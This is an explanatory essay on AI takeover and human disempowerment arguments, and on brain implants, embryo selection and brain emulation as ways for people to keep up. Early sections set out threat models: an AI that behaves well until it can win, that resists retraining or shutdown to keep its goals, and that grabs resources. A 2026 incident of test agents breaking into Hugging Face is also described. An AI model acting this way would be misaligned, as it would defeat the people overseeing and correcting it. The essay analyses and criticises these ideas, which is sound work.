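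2. Many different goals can produce good behaviour during training, so the AI may end up with goals that nobody intended. Evolution shaped people to leave descendants, and people invented contraception.
3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and harder to achieve if people switch the AI off or change its goals.
4. A superintelligence would therefore try to gain resources and resist correction, and people would be unable to stop it.
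5. People would die, either because the AI used up what they need to live or because it removed them as a threat.

The third step is Omohundro's argument, which Hawking had used. Suppose an AI's only goal is to catalogue as many beetles as possible, and its engineers plan to retrain it to catalogue moths. It would catalogue far fewer beetles after retraining, so an AI that plans ahead would have a reason to prevent the retraining, even if it had no fear of death or dislike of moths.

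An AI in conflict with humans would have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to win. Tests on weaker systems might then reveal little about what a stronger one would do. Yudkowsky and Soares think people would get only one real try at controlling such an AI, because if they failed, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. The paper on why superintelligent agents would absorb power calls control "inherently adversarial" and predicts that people would lose to a faster and more strategic opponent, whatever the initial constraints.

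The analogy with evolution is probably the easiest part of the argument to criticize. Engineers can test a model, look inside it and retrain it if they dislike what they find, but evolution involved no such inspection of brains. The analogy shows that a selection process can produce goals that differ from what it selected for, but not that this must happen or how much the goals will differ. Many people who use contraception, for example, also want children.

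The beetle example also assumes an AI that cares about what happens after Friday. An AI that wanted only to answer the current question would have no reason to mind being retrained afterwards. This objection was stronger when AI mostly answered questions. Companies now want agents that pursue a goal for days and work around obstacles, and the argument applies best to such systems.

Critics also point out that an AI would need more than intelligence to mine copper or repair a power station. An AI that killed everyone while it still needed people for repairs, as in Lo and Zhao's model, would eventually break down too. This suggests that an AI would need robots and automated factories before it could take over. People are keen to build both, which makes the argument less reassuring.

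Perhaps the most important disagreement is about whether people would get only one chance to keep control. If AI abilities grow in small steps, weaker systems should go wrong first, in ways that people survive and can learn from. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a plan of this sort from the computer scientist Boaz Barak. AI monitors would help people stay in control, and aligned AIs would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. However, Barak thinks that people would quickly lose control on the current path. The plan also needs a cap on the speed of progress, and he does not know a good way to impose one.

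Yudkowsky and Soares argue well that a superintelligence could take over, but their argument that it would is much weaker. To be as certain as they are, one would need to have almost no doubt about any step in the argument. If, for illustration, four steps each had an 80 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all four were right would be about 41 per cent. The actual steps may well depend on one another, which would change the result. Even so, a 41 per cent chance of takeover would be an appalling risk.

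### Losing influence gradually

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI ever tried to seize it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, traces the idea to Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), in which humanity goes out "with a whimper".

According to this argument, institutions serve people partly because people make them do so, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's work and taxes. That need weakens when AI can do the work, as Drago and Laine also argue. People then have to rely more on votes and purchases to influence institutions, just as they have less money and fewer ways to make trouble.

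A hypothetical electricity company shows how this could happen.

At first people run the power company, and households buy most of its electricity. AI replaces the clerks, then the engineers and finally the managers, because competitors that automate can charge less. Data centres outbid households until they are buying 95 per cent of the electricity. When supply runs short, the company cuts off homes first, because one data centre is worth more to it than a town.

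The households appeal to the government. It would once have stepped in quickly, because cold and angry workers might strike, which would reduce the wages it could tax. But most of its revenue now comes from AI companies, and AI systems do most of its administration and policing. The minister could still order the company to reconnect the homes, but offers a grant for blankets instead, because the ministry's AI advisers correctly forecast that reconnection would reduce revenue and drive businesses abroad.

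Voters could remove the minister if enough of them agreed about what had gone wrong. But by this time AI produces most of the news and entertainment, and many people also talk to it in the evening as they would to a friend. Stories and opinions spread if they hold attention, whether or not they benefit their audience, and the electricity company can pay for many of them. The belief that homes should come first begins to seem old-fashioned.

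Each change makes the others harder to undo. The company's profits pay for lobbying, new laws favour data centres, and the data centres' owners pay for more of the culture. Every AI in the example did what its operator asked, so alignment in the narrow sense of obeying instructions would not have helped. Kulveit and colleagues therefore treat this as a separate danger from a takeover, and they think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

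Humans could lose control to AI systems without anyone dying, but *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which the loss is deadly. Robots become the main producers and consumers, and covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. People protest, but they no longer have the economic or political power to stop it, and most of them starve, though nobody intended to kill them. The scenario depends heavily on robots gaining legal rights and outnumbering human voters, since a human electorate could protect the farms. Critch and Tsimerman present it as a possibility to avoid, not as a forecast.

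*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a shorter path, in which AI takes people's jobs and they can no longer afford to survive. Much of the remedy would then be meeting people's needs. That would keep the households in the example warm but not give them back their influence over the company or the minister.

### Could people stop the gradual route?

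Critics doubt that people would put up with this. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, while real societies also push back. Households would probably be protesting, suing and voting long before data centres bought 95 per cent of the electricity. Jedlička borrows from Alex Roland's history of military technology the idea that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

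*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that 57 per cent of Americans surveyed by Reuters/Ipsos in 2026 opposed the construction of a data centre in their community. Such resistance does not guarantee a good outcome. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause severe social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives. All countries can also pursue advanced AI at the same time, and a country that holds back may worry about those that go ahead.

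Owners and voters can refuse too. The electricity company's shareholders could tell it to supply homes first, though they would lose money to less generous competitors unless the law required every company to do the same. Voters could demand such a law, and it would work as long as the government obeyed the voters and the police and army obeyed the government. Rulers who wanted to ignore the public have had to worry that soldiers would refuse to fire on a crowd, a risk they might not face with machines.

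A more hopeful reply is that aligned AI could defend its users. Every household could have an adviser as capable as the ministry's, which would explain who was gaining from the shortages, find neighbours with the same complaint and draft the new law. This would help considerably, because people today often lack the time and expertise to protect their interests. But the company would have advisers too, and could afford more of them. Similarly, an excellent lawyer for every tenant would help tenants a great deal without making them as powerful as their landlords. The advice would help most if people used it while they still had something to bargain with.

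The process may also be slower than pessimists expected. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a lecture by Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He argued that pessimists told five or ten years ago about today's AI would have predicted much more joblessness and disempowerment than there is. That is a fair point about timing, but Ball conceded that he could be wrong. He also conceded that "many foundational tenets of liberalism" might have to go if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete human ones, which is how the electricity company's troubles start.

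### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI test agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for developing and sharing AI, and exposed its internal infrastructure, The Harvard Crimson reported. In October, a hacker used AI agents to breach more than a hundred company websites. The July break-in is more relevant to losing control, because the October agents were serving a person's purpose, which makes that case ordinary crime with better tools.

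This evidence supports part of the argument for a sudden takeover, namely that large numbers of capable agents can do serious harm that their developer did not want. It supports the rest much less strongly, because an agent can break into a computer system during a task without having any lasting goal of its own, let alone a plan to resist correction.

The incident is less relevant to gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if AI agents never broke a rule. Dramatic failures may slow that process by alarming people. Ball expects incidents to get worse and thinks governments will make many of their AI rules during a crisis. But a slow loss of human influence might never cause a crisis that forced anyone to act.

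### Handing over control on purpose

Some people expect humanity to give up control voluntarily. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with a developer building AI at a large company in San Francisco. The developer said he didn't prefer permanent rule by a benevolent AI, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and it was much better than everyone dying. Teslo found this attitude common there. The idea is usually called "handover", and critics call the belief in it "handoverism".

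The main argument for handing control to AI is that machines will make better decisions. Mills (2026) sets it out using self-driving cars in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Once statistics show that these cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, if at all. Likewise, if AI could prevent disasters and cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide would be irrational and perhaps unethical.

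This argument is persuasive for self-driving cars, where passengers still choose the destination and nearly everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the passengers have delegated achieving a goal but kept the power to set it. Governing a country largely means choosing between goals, such as lower taxes and better hospitals, and no equivalent of crash statistics can show which choice is right. Even if an AI were far better than people at predicting the results of each policy, that would not give it the right to choose one for them.

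Setting goals is sometimes hard to separate from carrying them out, because large goals contain smaller ones. A government that asks an AI to "improve public health" lets it decide how much to spend on the old and how much on the young. If officials approve a thousand such plans a week, they may be setting goals only formally. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. People could then still have the right to overrule the machines but not know when to use it.

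Proposals for handing control to AI differ in how much people would give up. The writer Scott Alexander has described five versions, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists as "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". In the last, once people are convinced that a godlike AI is fully aligned, they ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Teslo thinks Alexander favours this version, but doubts that anyone could be sure enough of the AI's benevolence. If people were wrong, they would have given a misaligned superintelligence everything that Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to take by force.

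Control by an AI would raise a problem of consent even if the AI were benevolent. Teslo asks what democracy would mean under such an AI, and at what point most of humanity would have agreed to it. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, objects to AI doing everything essential while people live off the benefits. These objections apply even if the AI makes no mistakes. An adult might reasonably refuse a guardian who would manage their life better than they do, and a decision made for all of humanity would also bind people who had refused.

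It is hard to tell how many people want humans to hand control to AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports such a handover. Ball calls the expectation that machines will take charge a "silent consensus", but says people share it because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. A smaller group would welcome AI as humanity's successor, whereas most supporters of handover want people to survive and live well.

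The argument became public in November 2026, when Mills reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills linked this view to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. According to Castro, Amodei distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

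Williams does not believe the denial, but Mowshowitz finds it consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Most of the remarks Mills quotes concern particular tasks. The main exception comes from a 2024 essay, where Amodei suggested one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. He added that the AI's judgements would derive from human values, but this role is still closer to governing than to driving a car.

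Amodei's rivals sound more firmly opposed to a handover. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual one a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, said that people should not be okay with it. Yet all these companies are building systems to do more work without supervision, and Amodei accused unnamed competitors of using phrases like "human control" without changing what they build. An OpenAI employee known as roon, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that it is easy to oppose handover in principle, but organisations end up giving more of themselves to AI whatever their original goal, because those that do so succeed. If that is right, voluntary handover may turn into the gradual route without anyone deciding on it.

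Mowshowitz opposes handover, but apart from not building superintelligence, he thinks every alternative he has heard is worse or too unstable to last. Elon Musk expects superintelligence to leave people "like pet Labradors", though Mills notes that Musk has also backed connecting human brains to computers so that people keep an advantage.

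## Could people keep up by linking brains to machines or changing their genes?

Musk's remedy is close to the one Hawking recommended in 2001. Other options are to change people's genes or, more radically, to copy a whole human brain into a computer. Surgeons already fit brain implants and parents can pay to screen embryos, but neither has yet given anyone abilities beyond the ordinary human range. To keep up with AI, people would need to make large gains quickly.

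### What brain implants can do

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A brain-computer interface picks up these spikes through electrodes near the neurons, and software infers what the person intends. To train the software, a paralysed person repeatedly tries to move a hand or say a word while the device records. The software learns which patterns of spikes go with which attempts, and can then turn a new pattern into a cursor movement or a word.

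Neuralink, which Musk founded in 2016, uses a robot to insert flexible threads carrying electrodes into the brain. Its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, had been paralysed from the neck down for about eight years when he received his implant in January 2024. Until then he had used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick in his mouth. Vance writes in *The Merge* that the implant lets Arbaugh move a cursor by thinking about where he wants it to go. The title is Silicon Valley's name for the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one.

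The number of patients is still small but growing quickly. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Neuralink had 21 trial participants, up from 12 the previous September. Seven had surgery in London between October and December 2025, according to UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. By November 2026 the total had passed 30, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that could support an application to sell the device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains experimental.

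China already has a brain implant on the market. *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (王, 2026) reports that the country's regulator registered Neuracle's NEO system in March 2026 and that a patient in Shanghai received the first commercial implant in July. By December, about 120 people in China had lived with brain implants for more than a month, according to Yicai Global's *China's Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants*.

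Other implants restore speech. In September 2026 the American company Paradromics announced that its first participant, a woman in her 60s with motor neuron disease, had used its implant to talk to her grandchildren on the phone. Her first freely chosen sentence was "Okay, I have a lot to say." Casey Harrell, who has the motor neuron disease ALS, has used a different implant almost every day for nearly two years, and used it to write about the experience in a post with Card.

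These devices restore abilities that most people already have, usually at a lower speed. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a user who typed 22 words a minute with errors in 1.6 per cent of words. Cursor control is now about as fast as using a mouse. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), Neuralink reported a rate above 10 bits a second, while able-bodied people with a mouse manage 8 to 10.

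Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* gives rates of 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits a second for three people in a 2017 study. If the tests are comparable, the best rate has risen nearly threefold in about eight and a half years. Computers doubling in speed every 18 months, as Hawking assumed, would become about 50 times faster in that time. Musk expects implants to beat earlier records by orders of magnitude. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports more than 200 bits a second on the company's own benchmark, but the benchmark measures the device's capacity, and no person has communicated at anything like that speed.

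### Ten bits a second

Musk thinks the body limits how fast people can communicate their thoughts. "You just can't communicate through your fingers," he has said. "It's just too slow." Zheng and Meister (2024) argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that the limit is how fast the mind itself works.

Zheng and Meister count only the differences that change the result of a task. How hard a typist hits a key doesn't count, because the text comes out the same. A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information, so the typist works at about 10 bits a second.

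Slow fingers might explain this, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate thinking from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one means absorbing 65 bits. A recent record holder memorised the cube in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second. The colour-sensing cells of one eye can transmit far more, about 1.6 billion bits a second, and nobody knows why the brain uses so little of it.

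The table compares people with and without implants, counting one bit per character for typing and speech.

| Activity | Bits a second |
|---|---|
| Handwriting through an implant, 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Typing through an implant, 110 characters a minute | 1.8 |
| Speaking through an implant, 62 words a minute | 5 |
| Typing by hand, 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Playing the computer game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
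| Narrating aloud, 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards, world record | 18 |

If Zheng and Meister are right, an implant can mainly help people whose bodies are slower than their minds. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second however good the connection, and suggest that a telephone would be fast enough for him.

They also expect machines to outpace people. Roads are designed for human drivers, who process 10 bits a second, but once the last of them retires, engineers could rebuild the roads for machines that process thousands. People would then have to keep off the roads, "just as snails should avoid the highways".

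### How strong is the ten-bit argument?

Zheng and Meister's own survey lists some faster activities, including reading at 28 to 45 bits a second and recognising objects at 30 to 50. So 10 bits a second is a rough figure, and some people might speed up severalfold with a better interface. But this would hardly help them keep up with a computer. Angle points out in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that a modem from 1959 could carry 100 bits a second.

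The survey also leaves out the unconscious signals that keep people upright when they walk or trip. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times that including them would give a vastly higher rate (Zimmer, 2024). But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which matter most in a competition with AI.

Angle, who runs Paradromics, has a commercial interest in high-capacity implants, but he makes two good points. First, a device may have to record a lot of data to extract a short message, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. Second, experience is richer than decisions. He imagines a game in which players shoot a basketball into the left hoop if a screen shows a cat and the right hoop if it shows a dog. Each decision is only one bit of information, but nobody would enjoy the game if they only had to say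 "left" or "right". These points support building better implants for paralysed people, but they give no reason to expect that people with implants would outthink a machine.

In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) notes that all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so there might be a faster stream of thought that nobody has tapped yet. Jiang doubts this, partly because brains evolved to control muscles. The main rhythms of mammals' brains have stayed much the same even as brain volume grew several thousandfold, perhaps because muscles work at similar speeds in all mammals.

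Another problem is that the brain prepares words that a person then decides not to say, and an implant that read thoughts faster than the person could approve them might transmit those words. Jiang argues that a decoded thought counts as communication only once the person has selected and authorised it, which takes time.

The estimate of ten bits per second is a strong argument against Musk's claim about bandwidth, but a weaker one against Hawking, who wanted computers to add to human intelligence. At that rate, a person can choose between about a thousand options every second, and a short instruction can make a computer do an enormous amount of work. But people can give short instructions through a laptop, so they don't need brain surgery for this.

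In 2001, Kurzweil made a more ambitious proposal, in which tiny robots in the brain would communicate wirelessly with neurons and add trillions of connections. This might enlarge the slow part of the mind itself. Nobody has built such robots. The cause of the limit is also unknown, so we can't tell whether extra connections would lift it.

Information would also have to flow into the brain. Jiang thinks stimulation might speed up learning, but that nobody could upload a skill such as playing the piano. A pattern copied from a pianist's brain would have to fit the recipient's hands, muscles and sense of touch, and people develop that fit through practice. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts and abstract ideas directly into the brain, which would matter more than physical skills for keeping up with AI.

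### Choosing embryos

Parents who use IVF can already have a laboratory test their embryos' DNA, then choose among the embryos. For a trait such as intelligence, which thousands of DNA variants influence, the laboratory calculates a polygenic score, the sum of the estimated effects of the variants an embryo carries. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of many people. If one variant adds 0.1 of a point per copy and another subtracts 0.05, an embryo with two copies of the first and one of the second gets 0.15 of a point from them.

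The expected gain from choosing the embryo with the highest score is:

gain = E(n) × SD × √(R²/2)

n is the number of embryos. E(n) is how far above average the best of n random draws from a bell curve tends to be, which is 1.54 standard deviations for ten draws. SD is the standard deviation of the trait, 15 points for IQ. R² is the share of the differences between people that the score predicts. The formula halves it because siblings show only about half of the genetic variation found in the whole population.

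If a genetic score explains 5% of the variation in IQ (R² = 0.05), choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add about 3.65 IQ points on average (1.54 × 15 × 0.158). Siblings already differ by about 12 points on average.

R² should come from comparisons between siblings, because embryos from one couple would all have the same parents. In the general population, a score can seem more accurate than it is, because people who carry helpful variants often also had parents who carried them and gave them a better start. The US company Heliospect Genomics has told prospective customers that choosing the best of ten embryos would add more than six points, which would require an R² of about 0.135 between siblings. The table shows how much the gain depends on the score's accuracy.

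| R² between siblings | Gain with 10 embryos | Gain with 100 embryos |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| 0.10 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 0.20 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| 0.50 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

An R² of 0.5 is far beyond any existing score, and even at that level, choosing the best of ten embryos would gain less than one standard deviation. The real gain is usually smaller, because many IVF patients have only a few usable embryos and the one with the highest score may not lead to a birth.

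Small average gains could still matter for a whole society. If every child gained 3.65 IQ points and scores still followed a bell curve, the number of people with IQs above 145 would roughly double. But nearly all parents would have to use IVF for that to happen.

In 2025, US companies including Nucleus Genomics and Herasight began offering to score embryos for intelligence, which no federal law forbids. British clinics may test embryos only for serious medical conditions.

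### Editing embryos

Editing could in principle go further, because it can introduce variants that neither parent has. Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, and later generations inherit the change. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births of gene-edited children, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

Two American start-ups revived the idea of editing human embryos in 2025. Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether it can be made safe, and Manhattan Genomics set out to correct disease genes. Neither offered to raise intelligence, which would require changes at hundreds or thousands of places in the genome. Each edit risks damaging DNA elsewhere, and researchers do not know exactly which variants cause the differences in intelligence that polygenic scores predict.

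Legal barriers are also high. Since 2015 Congress has barred the FDA from considering trials of edited embryos intended for pregnancy. British law forbids clinics to implant such embryos, and China made doing so a crime in 2021. Hawking expected some people to break laws like these, and He Jiankui's experiment suggests Hawking was right.

Hawking's own objection, in the answer Angelica published, applies regardless of the law or the accuracy of the scores. A child from an embryo that parents choose in December 2026 will turn 18 in 2045. Laboratories might one day make eggs and sperm from an embryo's cells and breed several generations in a dish, which would multiply the gain, but the resulting child would still have to grow up. Enhanced children might help humanity if the transition to advanced AI is slow, but they will be too young to do anything about the AI systems of the 2020s and 2030s.

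### Copying a whole brain

Whole brain emulation would replace the slow biological hardware altogether. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish it from simulation, which reproduces only what a brain does. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate their style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would reproduce the processes inside the brain that produce behaviour, so it would have the memory too, if the original person did. Building one would take four main steps:

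1. **Recording.** Researchers measure how neurons fire while the brain is alive.
2. **Scanning.** After death, they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them under an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons and their connections, and people correct its mistakes.
3. **Modelling.** They write equations for the neurons and connections, and adjust them until the model fires as the living brain did.
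4. **Running.** A computer runs the model and connects it to a real or virtual body, which supplies sensations and carries out movements.

Scientists have mapped the wiring of several adult fruit fly brains, and models of the whole fly brain reproduce some known activity. The cost of tracing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm mapped to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, tracing the roughly 100 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $10 trillion. Mammals' neurons are also harder to trace because they are larger and more complex.

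Recording brain activity is further behind. No method has captured individual spikes from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Computers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but with simplified neurons and without the data to match any particular person. It is also unclear which details a faithful copy needs, since hormones, supporting cells and individual proteins may all matter. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation.

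AI already does much of the tracing and may speed up the rest. But if emulation needs very capable AI to succeed, it will arrive too late to keep people ahead of that AI. The scan also destroys the brain, so it could not improve a living person's mind. People who remained biological would not keep up, and would have to compete with the copies as well as AI.

### Would a merged person stay in charge?

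Kurzweil expected that if brain links worked as well as he hoped, the machine part would keep growing until the hybrid brain was "99.999…% nonbiological" and the biological part was trivial, an outcome he did not consider a defeat.

A small part of a mind can direct a much larger part. Hunger depends on small regions deep in the brain, but it can get the rest of the brain to plan a meal. The biological part of a merged person might likewise choose the goals and leave the planning to the machine.

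Supervising that planning would be harder. If the machine part made a million decisions a second, a person working at 10 bits a second could approve or reject at most ten of them, with no time to understand any. The person would have to trust the machine to pursue their goals in all the others. Someone who merged with a machine would therefore still face the alignment problem. A failure could also be harder to notice, because the machine might supply the memories and advice the person used to check it.

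Jiang's requirement that people authorise what an implant expresses would give them more control but slow the hybrid down to human speed. In a competitive world, people who waited for their biological brain to approve each step would fall behind those who didn't, much as uploads that prefer to think for themselves fall behind in Bostrom's scenario.

Angle describes a milder version of the problem in robotic limbs. An AI copilot can control most of the movement of a paralysed person's robotic arm, but he argues that this reduces the person's agency, their sense of being in control. People may accept that loss for an arm while implants are still crude. The loss would be much greater if the copilot did most of their thinking.

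A merged person might also depend on whoever supplied the machine. Zheng and Meister report that the main companies making electronic eye implants for blind people went out of business, leaving patients with abandoned hardware in their eyeballs. Someone who did most of their thinking on a company's computers could lose most of their ability to think if the company failed, raised its prices or changed the software.

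## Would enhanced people displace everyone else?

Enhancement may come too slowly for people to match machines, but enhanced people could still outdo everyone else. Hawking presumed that unimproved people would then "die out, or become unimportant", two outcomes with different causes.

If some families can buy enhancements and others can't, that alone could split society and make people without them unimportant. The two groups would split into separate species only if they stopped having fertile children together, which normally takes many generations. Neither split would make anyone die out, since that would take killing, starvation or too few births.

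Unenhanced people could also disappear without anyone displacing or harming them, if families gradually chose enhancement for their children. If 30 per cent of the remaining unenhanced families did so in each generation, fewer than 3 per cent of the original unenhanced families would still be unenhanced after ten generations.

### Silver's two classes

The Princeton geneticist Lee Silver imagined both splits happening. *It's not the meek who will inherit* (Silver, 1998) describes the United States in 2350. A tenth of Americans, the "GenRich", carry synthetic genes designed in laboratories, and each generation adds more. Some GenRich families specialise in science, others in music, business or sport. Everyone else is a "Natural". The GenRich control the economy and the media, while Naturals do low-paid work and attend state schools that teach only the skills those jobs require. In earlier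 centuries some Natural families saved enough to buy their children a place among the GenRich, but by 2350 hardly any can.

Then a survey finds that 90 per cent of mixed couples are infertile. Biologists in the story predict that the classes will be separate species by the end of the millennium and will have no more romantic interest in each other than people now have in chimpanzees.

In Silver's scenario, the Naturals have become unimportant but have not died out. They still make up 90 per cent of the population, and the GenRich employ them. Their position would be weaker if machines could do their jobs for less.

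Silver thought bans on enhancement would fail because anyone with money could run a clinic as a small business, whereas a nuclear weapon costs billions of dollars and requires materials that governments control. He expected parents, not governments, to drive demand.

Hawking's timetable was too optimistic. He expected scientists to identify all 100,000 human genes within a decade, and to work out what each one does a decade or two later. Humans have only about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, and biologists still don't know what some of them do. The biologist Matthew Willmann raised a similar difficulty in Live Science's *Stephen Hawking Said 'Superhumans' Will Replace Us. Was He Right?*. He learns what plant genes do by growing many damaged plants, which is possible because "plants don't cry". Willmann thought superhumans were possible, but not soon.

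### What would keep the classes apart?

In Silver's story, money, separate schools and pressure from parents keep the GenRich from marrying Naturals. The two groups later become unable to have children together, though nobody planned this. The social barrier therefore has to last for centuries before a biological one develops.

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on marriage. Suppose the GenRich are a tenth of the population, and in every generation they gain the 3.65 IQ points calculated earlier for choosing the best of ten embryos. Suppose also that half the children of mixed couples become GenRich and half become Naturals. The average gap between the classes then changes as follows:

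new gap = old gap × (1 − x/1.8) + 3.65

Here x is the share of GenRich people who marry Naturals, and the 1.8 comes from the relative sizes of the two classes. The table starts from a gap of zero.

| GenRich who marry Naturals | Gap after 10 generations | Later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 points | Keeps growing |
| 10% | 28.6 points | Levels off at about 66 |
| 40% | 15.1 points | Levels off at about 16 |
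| 90%, as if class made no difference | 7.3 points | Stays at 7.3 |

These figures assume that every generation gains as much as the last, which probably overstates the gains. But they show that a small advantage can become large over about 250 years if the classes rarely intermarry, and that it stays small if they intermarry freely.

A social barrier can last that long without creating new species. Many Indian castes have married almost entirely among themselves for more than a thousand years, and their members can still have children with people from any other group. Silver's own comparison with dogs also supports this point. He notes that breeders turned grey wolves into poodles and St Bernards within a hundred generations. The two breeds can still have fertile puppies together.

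In nature, separated populations can take an extremely long time to lose the ability to interbreed. Discover's *Humanzee, please (?)* quotes the biologists Jerry Coyne and H. Allen Orr, who report that some bird species can produce living hybrids after more than 15 million years apart, though they doubt that mammals could.

Engineers might create separate human species much faster. Horses have 64 chromosomes and donkeys have 62, which is one reason mules are sterile. If GenRich families carried extra or rearranged chromosomes, their children with Naturals might also have trouble reproducing. However, a clinic skilled enough to cause this problem could probably help couples overcome it. The classes would probably become separate species only if few people on either side wanted children together.

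### A treaty to protect the species

The legal scholars Annas, Andrews and Isasi wanted to stop this process before it began. *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002) sets out their draft Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. Countries that joined would have to outlaw starting a pregnancy with an embryo that was cloned or that carried deliberate, inheritable genetic changes. They could not opt out of any part of the convention. The three scholars also wanted both acts to become international crimes.

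Annas and colleagues argued that human rights depend on everyone belonging to one species. If attempts to make "better" children succeeded, they wrote, a new species would eventually emerge, and it would probably regard ordinary people as "fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary people might see this coming and strike first. They concluded that no scientist or company had the right to take such a risk on everyone's behalf. They dismissed equal access to enhancement as "pie in the sky" in a world where fewer than 10 per cent of people had access to modern medical care.

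The draft treaty bans too much and too little. It would forbid doctors to correct the cystic fibrosis gene in an embryo, although this would only give the child the working version most people already have. But it would let parents choose among unaltered embryos, so every gap in the table above could arise legally. It also would not cover brain implants.

Countries have not agreed even on a binding treaty against cloning. In November 2003 a United Nations committee voted by 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to suspend talks on one, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). National laws have gone further, and the *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) counts more than 50 countries with rules that restrict altering future children's genes.

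Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) is partly a reply to Annas and colleagues. He doubts that there would be two camps, and expects people to have many different enhancements, with abilities that overlap with those of the unenhanced. He also points out that laws already stop people from enslaving one another, even though citizens differ greatly in strength and intelligence. For example, the tallest 90 per cent of the population could in principle gang up on the shortest tenth, but they don't.

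Bostrom's argument works best where the classes keep mixing. In the example of height, if the tall got rid of the shortest tenth, other people would become the shortest, so most people have a reason not to start. The same reasoning would protect unenhanced people if abilities varied smoothly, but not if there were a wide gap, because the GenRich would have no fear of being next.

The New Atlantis' *The Case for Enhancing People* is more confident, and calls worries about an "enhancement divide" largely illusory because existing institutions would keep the peace. Those institutions would have to keep working even after one class controlled the economy and the media, as in Silver's story. Bostrom himself makes an exception for beings so capable that a few of them could take over the planet. He thinks anyone who wanted to create one would have to make sure it had humane inclinations.

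### Would higher abilities mean higher moral status?

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama feared that enhancement would undermine the belief in human equality, which helps protect laws against slavery. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argued that equal rights rest on an essential quality that all humans share, which he called "Factor X". If some people engineered themselves into something else, it would no longer be obvious why everyone should count equally.

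Bostrom answers that Western societies have extended full moral status to women, non-white people and men without property, and that nobody else lost theirs as a result. He thinks societies could include posthumans in the same way. But those reforms corrected false beliefs about who was inferior, whereas posthumans really would be more capable. Unenhanced people would also need posthumans to grant them full moral status in return.

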